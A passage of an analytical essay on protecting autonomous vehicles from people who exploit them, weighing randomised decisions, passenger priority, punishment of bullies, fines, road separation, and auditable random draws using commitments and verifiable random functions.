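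Principle 9 of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, as the University of York quoted it to the law commissions, would prohibit distinctions based on age, gender or physical or mental constitution. In Osório and Pinto's story, the car leaves the road partly because it assigns a higher value to the young man's life than to the old man's. Random noise does not itself distinguish between people on these grounds, but adding it would only make the car act on the forbidden comparison less consistently.

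### Smaller penalties in place of collisions

Camara and Fox agree that programming a car to hit people occasionally would be unethical. They propose replacing the rare collision with a mild penalty that the car imposes more often. The mathematics of the game still works because a pedestrian weighs both the size and the probability of a penalty. They mention horns and jets of water, but study loss of personal space in detail.

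They build on the work of Edward Hall, who in 1966 described zones of distance around a person, including a social zone from 1.2 m to 3.6 m. Camara and Fox explain such zones by asking when a pedestrian has to trust an approaching vehicle. One limit is the vehicle's stopping distance, within which neither side can prevent a collision. Above a second distance, the pedestrian can get clear without any help from the vehicle. If she reacts in time *t*ₚ and walks at speed *v*ₚ, and the vehicle is *w* wide and moves at speed *v*, that distance is

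*v* × *t*ₚ + *w* × *v* / *v*ₚ.

A pedestrian has to trust an approaching car when it is far enough away to stop but too close for her to escape by herself. For example, suppose a car 2 m wide creeps forward at 2 m/s, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². A pedestrian who reacts in one second and walks at 1.1 m/s has to trust it when it is between about 1.3 m and 5.6 m away. For a vehicle moving at walking pace, Camara and Fox's calculation matches Hall's social zone to within 4%.

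A car could therefore move into this zone and make someone uncomfortable while keeping enough distance to stop. This would remove the intended risk of collision, but the car could still misjudge the distance or someone could fall.

It is much less clear that discomfort would deter a manipulator. In Osório and Pinto's model, the manipulator loses his gain whenever the car takes Action I. But if the car creeps forward and then stops, he has still blocked it, so the discomfort must outweigh all his amusement. If it creeps forward only half the time, the discomfort must be at least twice the amusement. An impatient pedestrian might well step back, but a griefer may enjoy the contest. The 2026 experiment can't settle this, because its single three-second penalty covers both closeness and collision.

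Innocent people would also receive this smaller penalty more often, and some would suffer more than others. A blind pedestrian may not understand why a car keeps advancing, and a wheelchair user may not be able to move away quickly. Camara and Fox consider the legal status of even mild penalties unclear. The nearest precedent they offer is a Facebook experiment, widely criticised in 2014, that made some users sad by showing them negative news stories without their consent.

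Mild penalties also weaken the case for randomness. A manufacturer would want collisions to be rare because they are terrible, but it can have the car sound its horn every time someone blocks it. If the horn is unpleasant enough that blocking the car isn't worthwhile, a manipulator will move even if they can predict the horn perfectly.

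## Changing what the manipulator gains or risks

Several defences can make manipulation unprofitable without keeping the decision rule secret. The car can use its horn predictably, and fines can deter manipulators once someone has identified them. A manufacturer can also change how the car treats people who exploit it, and a city can change the road.

### Putting the passengers first

In Osório and Pinto's model, a manipulator gains nothing if the car always protects its passengers (Action I), and he risks a collision. His enjoyment of the passengers' harm, *u*, then has no effect on his decision, so passenger priority deters him even if his *u* is 1,000, which is far too high for symmetric noise to deter him.

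Innocent people pay for this whenever leaving the road would have done less harm. Let *a* again be the expected harm of leaving the road and *b* the larger expected harm of staying on it. Passenger priority adds *b* − *a* to the harm in each innocent emergency, and each attack it deters spares the passengers *a*. Leaving out people's concern for one another's losses, the number of deterred attacks needed per innocent emergency is

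(*b* − *a*) / *a*.

If the risk is 0.25 when the car leaves the road and 0.5 when it stays, passenger priority must deter one attack for every innocent emergency. Randomising only in exposed scenes must deter one attack for every three innocent emergencies. If leaving the road is much safer, with a risk of 0.05 against 0.5, passenger priority must deter nine attacks for every innocent emergency, which is hard to imagine on any real street.

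Osório and Pinto mention an argument that a car should put its passengers first because they own it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a robotaxi, whose passengers have only paid for a ride. Buyers may still want a car that puts its passengers first. In the 2016 surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, participants approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more people, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers at all costs. Makers competing for customers therefore have a commercial reason to favour passengers. The surveys concerned accidents, so they don't show what people would want a car to do when someone steps into the road to hurt its passengers.

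European law limits the priorities a maker can program into a car. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles prohibits makers from prioritising the protection of life inside the vehicle over the protection of life outside it, according to Comenius Blog's *Top priority*. It also forbids them to value lives differently by age, so they could not program a car to leave the road because a pedestrian was younger than the passenger.

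The clause on life outside the vehicle matters because the European Commission defines unreasonable risk by comparing the overall risk to occupants and other road users with the risk from a manually driven vehicle. By that measure alone, a maker could offset extra pedestrian deaths by saving more passengers. The clause doesn't require makers to put people outside the vehicle ahead of passengers. A car that brakes in its lane and never swerves into danger, as Lawlor recommends, could probably still comply.

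### Punishing a bully in the next round

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tried threatening the manipulator with delay, rather than with the injury he risks under passenger priority. They started from the "folk theorem" of game theory, which shows that players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation if each can punish the other later. Punishing someone usually leaves the punisher worse off too, so they looked for the punishment that harms the car least.

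In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best reply. Here the car leads and the human driver follows. Let π be the car's strategy, *M*(π) the driver's best reply to it, and *V*_car and *V*_driver their expected scores. A Stackelberg punishment is the strategy π that solves

maximise *V*_car(π, *M*(π)), subject to *V*_driver(π, *M*(π)) ≤ θ,

where θ is the highest score the car will let the driver reach. Without a cap, the car simply does as well as it can for itself. A lower cap hurts the driver more, and usually the car as well.

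The team tested this in an online game in which two cars approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The closer car has the right of way, but the other driver can take the bridge first and force it to back off. Players earned 13 cents for each crossing, minus one cent for every two seconds it took.

Without a cap, the self-driving car's best strategy was to bully the human by always crossing first. The harshest punishment was to block the bridge forever. Cooper and colleagues chose a cap of two cents, which made the car drive onto the bridge, hold the player up for 18 seconds and then finish crossing. The car did this only in the round after a player had bullied it, and returned to normal driving once the player respected the right of way. It honked while being bullied and throughout the punishment.

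Each participant played 20 rounds, with 37 participants facing the punishing car and 18 facing a cautious car that always backed off. The cautious car was bullied by 16 of the 18, all of them more than once. The punishing car was bullied by 31 of the 37, but 14 of those stopped after the first time and most of the other 17 gave up after a few more rounds. The difference in how many players bullied the car again is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.0016).

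This is better evidence of deterrence than the Sequential Chicken experiment, because the study included a comparison group whose car never retaliated. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from the delay and how much from the horn. Cooper and colleagues found informally that players didn't understand the car's behaviour without the horn, although comments after the game suggested that it was the delay that changed their minds. Players also risked only a few cents, in a game where nobody could get hurt.

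### When the driver doesn't come back

The punishment depends on a second meeting. In the simplified version of the game that the team used to compute it, a player earns about 12 cents by crossing first and 10 cents by letting the car cross first. Bullying therefore gains him two cents, or four seconds. The punishment cuts his next payment to two cents, which costs him at least eight. If ρ is the chance that he meets the car again and it recognises him, bullying stops paying once

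ρ × 8 ≥ 2,

so ρ must be at least 25%. In the experiment it was 100% in every round except the last.

A commuter who forces his way past one robotaxi may well meet another from the same fleet. That car could retaliate only if the company kept a shared record of number plates, which would raise the same privacy problems as any system that tracks people across the fleet. Retaliation might also punish someone else driving the commuter's car. In the game, the punishment came in the next round and a horn signalled the reason for it, but a driver whom a robotaxi holds up days after the offence will probably just conclude that robotaxis drive badly.

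A harsher punishment could make up for a low ρ, but the block soon becomes absurdly long. If ρ is 1%, the car would have to block the bully for about 400 seconds to cancel a gain of four seconds. Everyone queuing behind him would wait too, but the formula includes only the scores of the car and the bully. Even the original 18-second block would delay five waiting drivers by a total of 90 seconds.

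Computing the punishment for a real junction would also be difficult. Cooper and colleagues reduced the bridge to four positions for each car and allowed each side ten moves, and the resulting tree of possibilities still had 2.6 million nodes. Their fast algorithm works only if the players take turns and the result of every move is certain. If players can move simultaneously, or chance affects the outcome, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

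The approach does little to deter a pedestrian who stands in front of a car for fun. He isn't trying to get anywhere, so making him wait next time wouldn't punish him.

### More assertive driving

A car can also deny a bully any gain immediately by taking its turn when it is entitled to. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reported that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the change was necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic, and that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive. His reason was traffic flow rather than manipulation, but the change also affects what a bully can gain.

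The four-way stop is the clearest example. Bindley said in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that a Waymo arriving at the same time as a human driver would always let the human go first. A Waymo that arrives first is now more likely to go first. Once it is in the junction, a driver who expected it to yield would have to hit it to get ahead.

The car will still brake if another driver pulls out first. Assertive driving therefore works best against people who exploit an opening the car gives them. It is less effective against drivers who are willing to push in, and it has no effect on someone standing at the car's bumper.

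The same approach could discourage cut-ins. At 50 km/h, following half a second more closely shortens the gap by about 7 m, more than the length of most cars. It also leaves half a second less to react if the vehicle ahead brakes, so the maker would be reducing safety on every journey to inconvenience a few drivers.

Some people have already found the new style unsettling. Marc Schreiber told Bindley that a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had walked past its front on a crosswalk. Police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped another Waymo for an illegal U-turn. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* described a video of a Waymo trying to overtake police cars that were slowing freeway traffic to protect road workers. Nobody has shown that assertive programming caused any of these incidents, and according to NPR, Waymo never intended its cars to bend the rules.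 But the incidents show why a maker needs to distinguish the courtesy it wants to remove from the deference that pedestrians and police depend on.

Waymo's crash figures show no sign that its cars have become more dangerous. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had over the 270 million miles to the end of June 2026. BGR's *Waymo Still Thinks It Can Make Your Streets Safer* reported the company's figure as 90% after 127 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% after 220 million.

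This apparent improvement rests on very few crashes. When the reduction was 92%, Waymo estimated that driving 4 million miles a week prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight days. That implies human drivers would have roughly one such crash every 4.2 million miles, or 64 over 270 million miles. With a 95% reduction, Waymo would have had about three. Three more crashes would have returned the figure to about 90%, so the rise from 90% to 95% is not evidence that assertive driving is safer.

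Crashes that injure pedestrians are more common and more relevant here. An earlier Waymo study found 92% fewer of these over 56.7 million miles, and the latest figure is 93%. If human drivers' crash rate stayed the same, the reduction over the later miles alone was also about 93%. A large increase in danger to pedestrians should have lowered this figure noticeably, but a small one might not have, because the totals mix miles from before and after the change and the software improved in other ways. The data come only from urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as analysts pointed out in Quartz (2026). Since the figures count only crashes, they can't show whether people now take advantage of the cars less often.

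### Judging the other person's intent

All these defences apply to everyone who behaves in a certain way, whatever their reasons. Veljko Dubljević, a researcher at North Carolina State University, wants the car to consider those reasons. He objects that current approaches to the ethics of self-driving cars ignore malicious intent, according to Route Fifty's *AI for self-driving cars doesn’t account for crime*.

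In Dubljević's example, an empty autonomous vehicle is about to crash into a car carrying five people and can avoid it only by hitting a pedestrian. A rule that minimises harm would sacrifice the pedestrian. But Dubljević argues that if the five were terrorists who had set up the situation to kill the pedestrian, you might want the vehicle to hit their car.

He proposes the agent-deed-consequence model, which bases a moral judgement on whether the person's intention, the action itself and the outcome are each good or bad. For example, running a red light is normally a bad deed, but someone might do it to get out of an ambulance's way, with a good intention and a good outcome.

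The car in Osório and Pinto's model considers only the outcome. If it also considered the agent and the deed, it could stay on the road when a pedestrian had stepped out to hurt its passengers, and leave the road for someone who had stumbled. An attacker who knew this would expect the car to stay on the road (Action I) every time. In principle, this would deter attackers as passenger priority does, but without the harm to innocent people.

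An autonomous car can't detect a pedestrian's intent. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) reports that a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a nine-year-old who ran into the street mid-block near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child was not seriously hurt. Under a rule that treated a sudden step into the road as a sign of malice, that child would have been wrongly classed as malicious.

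Even a fairly accurate judgement of who is an attacker would do more harm than good if attackers are rare. In the running example, misjudging an innocent person adds as much harm as deterring an attack prevents, so the car must deter more attacks than it misjudges innocent people. Suppose one in 1,000 people who step out too late is an attacker, and the car mistakes 1% of the others for attackers. It would misjudge about ten innocent people for each attack it could deter. If the deterrent worked perfectly, attackers would stay away, and everyone the car identified as an attacker would be innocent.

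The mistakes might also mainly affect particular groups. Software that learned to recognise a suspicious way of walking could misread someone who is drunk or has a disability that affects their gait. The EU regulation forbids makers from programming a car to value lives differently on grounds such as disability, so a maker would have trouble defending a system that did so indirectly.

Judging another driver's intent might be easier, since he is in view for longer. Li, Hua and Sun (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making Framework for Considering Malicious Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections*, designed software that estimates how likely another vehicle is to behave maliciously at a junction without traffic lights. They tested it only in simulation, and assumed that vehicles share their position and speed and that each knows what the others stand to gain, which a malicious driver has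 no reason to reveal. The software also gives safety more weight as a collision gets closer, which is sensible for avoiding crashes but probably means giving way to the malicious driver, as he wanted.

Dubljević wants further studies in virtual reality and thorough tests in driving simulators before his model is used. His experiments so far gave people written descriptions. Better studies of human judgement could establish how much a bad intention should count, but they wouldn't help a car detect one. The model is better suited to a court, which can hear evidence about why someone stepped out.

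### Separating cars from people

Osório and Pinto consider redesigning the system to restrict how people interact with autonomous vehicles. A city could use fences, footbridges or separate lanes to keep manipulators from stepping in front of the cars. Osório and Pinto see this approach as consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, because the protection still works when everyone knows the decision rule. It also doesn't depend on estimating *u* or *d*, so it could stop people who are too angry or drunk to weigh the risks.

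They doubt that fencing roads is practical, because it would be costly and require enormous changes to roads and cities. They give no figures, but the delay to pedestrians is easy to calculate. If a fenced road has a crossing every 200 m, someone midway between two crossings has to walk an extra 200 m to reach the opposite pavement. At 1.1 m/s that takes about three minutes, even when no robotaxi is coming. Fencing would therefore delay all pedestrians because a few of them obstruct cars. It would also discourage walking, which Millard-Ball hoped autonomous vehicles might encourage.

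A robotaxi also has to stop where people can get in and out, so any fence needs gaps, and a manipulator can wait at one of them. Keeping pedestrians off the road wouldn't have stopped the Denver man either, since he blocked the Waymo with his own car. Separation makes the most sense on roads such as freeways, where pedestrians are already rare and speeds are high.

### Blocking a whole fleet

Road layout also affects how much harm a group of manipulators can do together. Shah and Nagaraja (2019), in *A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles*, simulated attackers who station themselves around a city and disable any driverless delivery vehicle that comes near. A denial-of-service (DoS) attack stops a system from working without stealing or altering anything. Shah and Nagaraja assumed that each successful attack would delay a vehicle by ten minutes.

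The attackers in the study jammed the vehicles' sensors, but only the delay affects the simulation's results. Standing in front of each vehicle for ten minutes would have much the same effect, unless the police intervened.

A fleet that always takes the shortest route is easy to disrupt, because many shortest routes share the same few roads. In London, 30 attackers on those roads made 70% of deliveries late. When Shah and Nagaraja had each vehicle assign random scores to the roads and take the route with the lowest total, no deliveries were late. This kind of randomness adds travel time but doesn't put pedestrians at risk. However, the attackers could adapt by moving to the few roads that connect parts of the city, which even a random route often has to use. In many of the cities studied, 10 to 30 attackers could still delay 20% to 50% of deliveries.

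Chicago, where the streets form a grid with many parallel routes, did somewhat better than most of the other cities. When vehicles took the shortest route, about 60% of deliveries there were late, compared with 80% to 100% in most of the others. Shah and Nagaraja conclude that most of the ten cities they studied would need better infrastructure, with more alternative routes, to defend driverless fleets.

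They didn't test such a network, so the conclusion rests on the failure of the routing methods they tried. Only the London and Beijing simulations used real delivery records, and London's dated from 2007. For the other eight cities, they applied London's delivery schedules to local maps. They left out congestion, which would make an attack more damaging, but they also assumed vehicles don't know which roads are under successful attack. A robotaxi company would know within minutes where its cars were stuck and could send the rest another way, which would be far cheaper than building roads.

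The two kinds of road redesign can also work against each other. If a city confined robotaxis to a few fenced lanes, pedestrians couldn't easily step in front of them, but the cars would have fewer alternative routes. One vehicle parked across a lane could then hold up every robotaxi behind it.

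## Combining the protections with deliberate uncertainty

It takes less randomness to deter a manipulator who expects a fine than one who expects to get away with it. Other protections also change how well randomness works, and some conflict with it. In the running example, the car must stay on the road with a probability μ of at least one third, which adds 0.083 to the expected harm in each innocent emergency. A second protection is therefore worth combining with randomness if it allows a smaller μ or makes the same μ deter more people.

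Osório and Pinto present secrecy, randomness, passenger priority and restricted roads as alternatives. Passenger priority and restricted roads can indeed replace randomness, because each works without it.

### Secrecy about the probability

Deterrence depends on what a manipulator believes μ to be, but the harm to innocent people depends on its true value. Suppose people believe that the car stays on the road one time in three, when it really does so one time in ten. The belief still deters the manipulator, and the extra harm per innocent emergency falls from 0.083 to 0.025.

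Observers will discover the difference, but more slowly than they would discover a pure bluff. If the car never stays, eight encounters are enough to cast serious doubt on the maker's claim that it stays one time in three. If it actually stays one time in ten, an observer would typically need about 20 encounters, because the car does occasionally stay.

Randomness also helps protect other secrets. In the law review article *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues (2017) compare this to poker, where a player who sometimes bluffs makes her cards harder to infer from her bets. Similarly, if an autonomous car's response varied a little, a driver who wanted to know exactly how closely he could cut in would have to average over many attempts.

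But secrecy can also waste randomness. If everyone believes the car always leaves the road, a true μ of one third harms innocent people and deters nobody. A maker that has built in real randomness should therefore want the public to know about it.

Game theorists have a more general version of this point. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which a player scores 2 if she moves at the same time as her opponent. If she first commits to choosing between her two moves with equal probability, the opponent changes his reply and she scores 3.5 on average. She gains only if he knows about the commitment and believes it.

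### A public rule with a secret seed

A maker can publish the whole rule and still leave the outcome of each encounter uncertain. Computers usually produce random-looking numbers from a seed, a starting value that determines all the numbers that follow. The maker could publish the value of μ, how the car compares the two harms, and the program that turns the seed into draws, and keep only the seed secret.

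A manipulator who has read everything except the seed can expect only to break even when μ is one third, and expects to lose if μ is slightly higher. If the seed leaks, the maker can replace it with another that works just as well. The design therefore satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, unlike a secret decision rule. The principle concerns only security, however, and publishing μ does not change how many innocent people are injured as a result of it.

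### Access control over the seed

An attacker who can read or predict the next draw will step out only when the car is going to leave the road. He then gains 0.25 on average and risks nothing, because he can wait for the next car if the draw goes against him. A leaked seed therefore removes most of the benefit of randomness, while innocent people, who can't see the draw, still face the one-in-three chance that the car takes the more harmful action.

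The random seed needs stronger protection than any other part of the decision system. A maker can keep it in the car's hardware security module, so that the main computer receives each random draw but never the seed. The car should also make a fresh draw for each encounter, because a stored list of future draws would be as useful to an attacker as the seed. An attacker who controls the main computer could still ignore the draws, so the maker also needs signed software.

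If a random number generator is poor, an attacker may be able to predict its output without stealing anything. Kroll and colleagues mention programs that derive a random value from how long they have been running, which an outsider might estimate. They also describe a generator that the US standards institute NIST approved in 2007. Cryptographers already knew that it could contain a back door, and later evidence suggested that the National Security Agency had very likely built one. Insiders are also a risk. A court convicted an employee of a US lottery association who had installed software on the computer that made the random draw and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets.

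Each vehicle needs its own seed, just as it needs its own identification key, so that an attack like the TU Berlin team's would expose the draws of only one car.

The maker also has to decide how often the car makes a random draw. If the planner had a one-in-three chance of choosing to stay at each update, it would have a 98% chance of choosing to stay at least once in ten updates. To keep the overall chance at one in three, the planner should either draw once and keep the result for the whole encounter, or cut the chance at each of the ten updates to about 4%. Drawing once gives an intruder a little longer to read the result before the car acts on it.

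### Auditing and the excuse of bad luck

If a car stays on the road and hits someone it should have avoided, the cause might be a faulty detector, an intruder or the random draw. The action looks the same in all three cases, so the maker can blame the random draw. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. Nobody can show that a single decision based on tails was improper, because tails was always possible.

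After a crash, a dishonest maker could also rerun the program with different seeds until it produced a number that justified staying on the road. With μ at one third, this would take only about three tries. Publishing the source code doesn't prevent this, because nobody can tell from the code alone which random number the car used.

Kroll and colleagues propose that the software calculate all its random choices from a recorded seed, so that an auditor can replay the decision. They add safeguards to stop the decision-maker from choosing a seed that gives the outcome it wants.

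One safeguard is a cryptographic commitment. The maker feeds a file, such as the decision rule, into a calculation that produces a short commitment and an opening key. The maker publishes the commitment and keeps the file and key private. Nobody can work out the file from the commitment. When the maker later reveals the file and key, anyone can confirm that they match the commitment, and the maker can't substitute a different file. The match proves that the rule existed in that exact form on the day the commitment was published.

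For the draw itself, a maker could use a verifiable random function. IETF's *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)* (2023), a specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a function that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone with the matching public key can check. On a car, it could work like this:

1. Before the car enters service, its security module generates the two keys, and the maker registers the public key with a regulator. The maker also publishes a commitment to the decision rule, including how it sets μ.
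2. When an encounter begins, the car forms an input from its own number, the encounter number and the latest value from a public source of random numbers.
3. The module applies the secret key to this input and produces a proof. The car converts the proof into an output and scales it to a number between 0 and 1.
4. In an exposed scene, the car stays on the road if the number is below μ and otherwise leaves.
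5. Afterwards, an auditor runs the checking procedure on the public key, the input and the proof. As IETF defines it, the procedure either returns the output or reports that the proof is invalid.

An invented log entry for one decision might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Car and encounter | Car 0417, encounter 1,062 |
| Decision rule | Version 8.2, with the commitment published before release |
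| Sensor data | Commitment to the full recording |
| Expected harm | 0.25 for leaving, 0.50 for staying |
| Probability of staying (μ) | 0.333 |
| Input to the random function | 0417, 1,062 and the public value for 14:05 |
| Output | 0.712 |
| Proof | A string of characters that the public key can verify |
| Action | Leave the road, because 0.712 is not below 0.333 |

The input and the key allow only one valid output, so the maker can't search for a better one after a crash. If the car had stayed on the road despite this entry, an auditor would know the draw was not the reason and could look for a fault or an intruder. Without encounter numbers, a maker could discard inconvenient draws or change their order. A jump from 1,061 to 1,063 would reveal a missing entry.

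The public value stops anyone from calculating the draws far in advance, even with a stolen secret key. NIST runs a source that publishes a new value every few minutes. Kroll and colleagues note that some people distrust it because of the earlier back door, and recommend mixing values from several sources. Releasing an old output and its proof doesn't help anyone predict the next draw.

Key generation needs supervision as well. An earlier draft, IETF's *VRF* (2022), warns that some versions of the function lose one of their security guarantees if whoever creates the keys is untrustworthy. A regulator could require a version without this weakness or supervise key generation.

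### What a verified draw leaves open

The proof confirms the 0.712 but not the 0.25 and 0.50. If the camera misjudged the roadside, the car could have followed its rule and still made a bad decision. To check for this, an investigator would have to replay the sensor recording, which is why the log contains a commitment to it. If Cruise had sent regulators such a commitment on the night of its 2023 collision, they could have checked whether the video it later played was the whole recording.

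A maker could refuse to open a commitment or claim to have lost the file. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an authority could then punish the maker and assume the worst about the contents. Intruders are also likely to target logs, and Papernot stresses that logs need protection against tampering. A car could send each commitment to an outside server within seconds, so that a log altered later would not match its commitment.

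Auditors can check a decision even if parts of the rule stay secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A maker could use one to prove that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gave the recorded action. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system of this kind, in which the public can audit secret data against secret rules and nobody can backdate an entry. Kroll and colleagues concede that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and a proof covering a car's whole neural network would probably be too slow for routine use. Proving only the last step, the comparison of the draw with μ, would take far less computation.

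Combining the protections with randomisation doesn't make the rule fair. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replied to Kroll and colleagues that randomisation and other technical tools can't guarantee an absence of bias, because bias often arises from wider social processes. A car might apply the same μ to everyone but detect wheelchair users later than other pedestrians. Wheelchair users would then face more emergencies, and therefore more unfavourable draws, even though every proof in the log was valid.

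An auditor may also want to confirm the overall rate. To measure a probability of one third to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes

*n* = 1.96² × (1/3 × 2/3) / 0.05² ≈ 340 trials.

The 340 emergencies should be run in a simulator, which is easy to do, rather than gathered from real crashes. Estimating a refusal rate of one in 5,001 to within half of that rate would take about 77,000 trials, which is still feasible in simulation.

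A car could behave differently in a test than it does on the road. Volkswagen designed engine software to do this in emissions tests. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that newer EU rules let regulators retest production vehicles in conditions that the maker can't fully anticipate. Verifiable logs would complement these tests by recording the decisions that cars make on the road.

### Fines and randomness together

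A fine reduces the randomness that the car needs. Let *r* again be the probability that a manipulator has to pay a fine of size *F*, whichever action the car takes. His expected result is then

(1 − μ)(1 − *q*)*u* − μ(1 − *p*)*d* − *rF*.

Manipulation stops paying when this is zero or less. Rearranging gives

μ ≥ [(1 − *q*)*u* − *rF*] / [(1 − *q*)*u* + (1 − *p*)*d*].

This joint condition extends Osório and Pinto's threshold to include punishment. With *r* at 3% and *F* at 5, the expected fine is 0.15, which lowers the required μ from 33% to 0.10 / 0.75, or about 13%.

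The table keeps *F* at 5. Its last column covers a man who blocks a stopped car for amusement. As assumed earlier, the car creeps forward at random and has a 50% chance of annoying him as much as the prank amuses him.

| Chance of a fine (*r*) | μ needed against a forced swerve | Extra harm per innocent emergency | μ needed against blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.667 |
| 1% | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0.633 |
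| 3% | 0.133 | 0.033 | 0.567 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Better evidence can therefore replace random driving. In the earlier chain of probabilities, an 80% chance of usable video gave an *r* of 5%, and at that level the car needs no randomness against a forced swerve. If the maker keeps usable video of only 48% of incidents, *r* is 3% and the car needs a μ of 13%. Storing more video costs money and reduces privacy somewhat, but it doesn't require a car to take the more harmful action.

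The law also has to punish the attempt. Suppose a court will fine the man only if passengers are harmed. With *r* at 3%, the fine lowers his gain from 1 to 0.85 in that outcome and has no effect in the others. The required μ is 0.2125 / 0.7125, or about 30%, barely less than without a fine. Denver's prosecutors took this weaker approach at first, when they declined to bring charges because the cars had suffered no damage.

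Combining the two also changes how many prevented attacks should be attributed to randomness. A 3% chance of this fine already deters anyone whose *u* is 0.6 or less, so a maker justifying a μ of 13% should count only the attacks by people with a stronger motive, whom the fine alone would not have stopped.

Randomness may in turn make fines harder to impose. If the car stays on the road and hits the man, his lawyer can argue that the maker's random draw caused his injuries, and a jury may see him as the victim. But police can usually identify someone the car has hit without trouble. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

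### Checking inputs when the car acts at random

Randomness won't deter someone who uses a painted figure, and he can keep trying at almost no risk or expense, whereas a malicious pedestrian takes a new risk with each attempt. With μ at one third, the car leaves the road for the figure two times in three, so two attempts have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) report in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that a randomised machine-learning defence can be less secure than a deterministic version of it. They also find that removing the randomness makes a defence easier to evaluate without weakening one that is truly robust. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible when attackers know how the defence works.

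*Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) reports that randomising both the training and the use of a model improved its robustness on intrusion-detection and spam-filtering data. But those tasks are very different from recognising a pedestrian on camera, and attackers have defeated several randomised defences for images by averaging over the randomness. A maker that wants an unpredictable car would do better to keep its perception deterministic and randomise only the final choice of action.

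Even then, random actions make it harder to detect anomalies, meaning behaviour that departs from the normal pattern. If a car should always leave the road in a certain scene, staying even once is evidence of a fault, but if it should stay a third of the time, staying once is not evidence of a fault on its own. If an intruder raised μ from one third to one half, a statistical check with a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 50 exposed emergencies to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Verified draws solve most of this problem because the checking software can compare each action with its own draw and the committed μ, so a single mismatch is enough to reveal a fault.

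Deliberate uncertainty similarly complicates regression testing, in which engineers rerun old scenes after a software update to see whether the car's behaviour has changed. With μ at one third, two runs of identical software will choose different actions 44% of the time (2 × 1/3 × 2/3). Engineers could waste days investigating differences caused only by chance, or dismiss a real fault as chance.

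A fixed seed makes these tests repeatable. If the old and new versions receive the same random draw in the same scene, any difference in their actions comes from the update. The maker should tie each draw to a labelled scene, because an update that requests one extra random number would otherwise shift all the later draws.

Testing with a single fixed seed isn't enough, though. If the seed gives a draw of 0.712, the car always leaves the road, and engineers never see what happens when it stays. They need to force both actions in every exposed scene, and then test the random generator separately. They must also keep test seeds out of production cars, since every employee who has run the tests could know them.

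The code that compares the draw with μ can be very short, which makes it a good candidate for software verification, a mathematical proof that a program always meets its specification. Kroll and colleagues noted in 2017 that aviation had adopted this method but carmakers had made little use of it. A proof about the code could show that the car stays on the road exactly when the draw is below μ, but not whether one third is an acceptable value for μ.

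### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have combined randomness, secrecy and human control in a working system. They didn't have enough officers to watch every road and terminal all the time. Before 2007 they alternated their checkpoints, which can produce a pattern an attacker could learn. ARMOR, a system built by Pita and colleagues, has chosen checkpoint locations since August 2007 and dog patrols since November 2007.

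ARMOR scores each possible set of checkpoints against each possible attack, using the chance of catching the attacker and the damage he could do. It then calculates the best probability for the police to assign to each set, and draws one at random. In an example with three locations and two checkpoints, it might give a 70% chance to guarding the two most valuable locations and 15% to each of the other pairs. The calculation assumes that attackers have watched long enough to know the probabilities but can't know the next draw. This is like making a rule public while keeping its random seed secret.

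The police keep some things secret, including how many types of adversary they plan for. They can also override the schedule when they have specific intelligence. Frequent overrides would destroy the randomness, so ARMOR warns officers who force an unlikely combination or forbid a likely one. A robotaxi company would need a similar control on remote staff, who could otherwise make the cars predictable by always giving the same instruction.

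In Pita and colleagues' calculations, weighted randomness did much better than giving every location the same chance. For one Friday, three dog units with weighted schedules scored 1.37, while six units with uniform schedules scored −1.47. These scores depend on the game's assumptions about attackers. Police made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, but without a controlled comparison, it's unclear whether ARMOR led to them.

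ARMOR's treatment of different adversaries would be useful for a car, because the carmaker doesn't know what a stranger wants. Suppose most malicious pedestrians have a *u* of 1 and a few have a *u* of 10. A μ of one third deters the first group, but a μ of five sixths is needed to deter both. The higher μ adds 0.125 to the harm in each innocent emergency, and each extra attack it deters spares the passengers 0.167. The higher μ would be worthwhile only if the second group made more than three attacks for every four innocent emergencies. A sensible carmaker would set μ to deter the common type and accept that this won't deter the rest.

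The airport comparison fails because the two random draws affect different people. The airport's draw decides which road the police watch, and an unlucky traveller loses a little time, whereas the draw in Osório and Pinto's model decides whether the car takes the action that may hit a pedestrian.

Osório and Pinto discuss no vehicle trial that tests these protections together, and they report no experiment of their own. Soni and Fox tested randomness on a real vehicle, but not fines or verifiable draws. Other trials may exist, but for now the case for combining the protections on a car depends on calculation and on experience from other fields.

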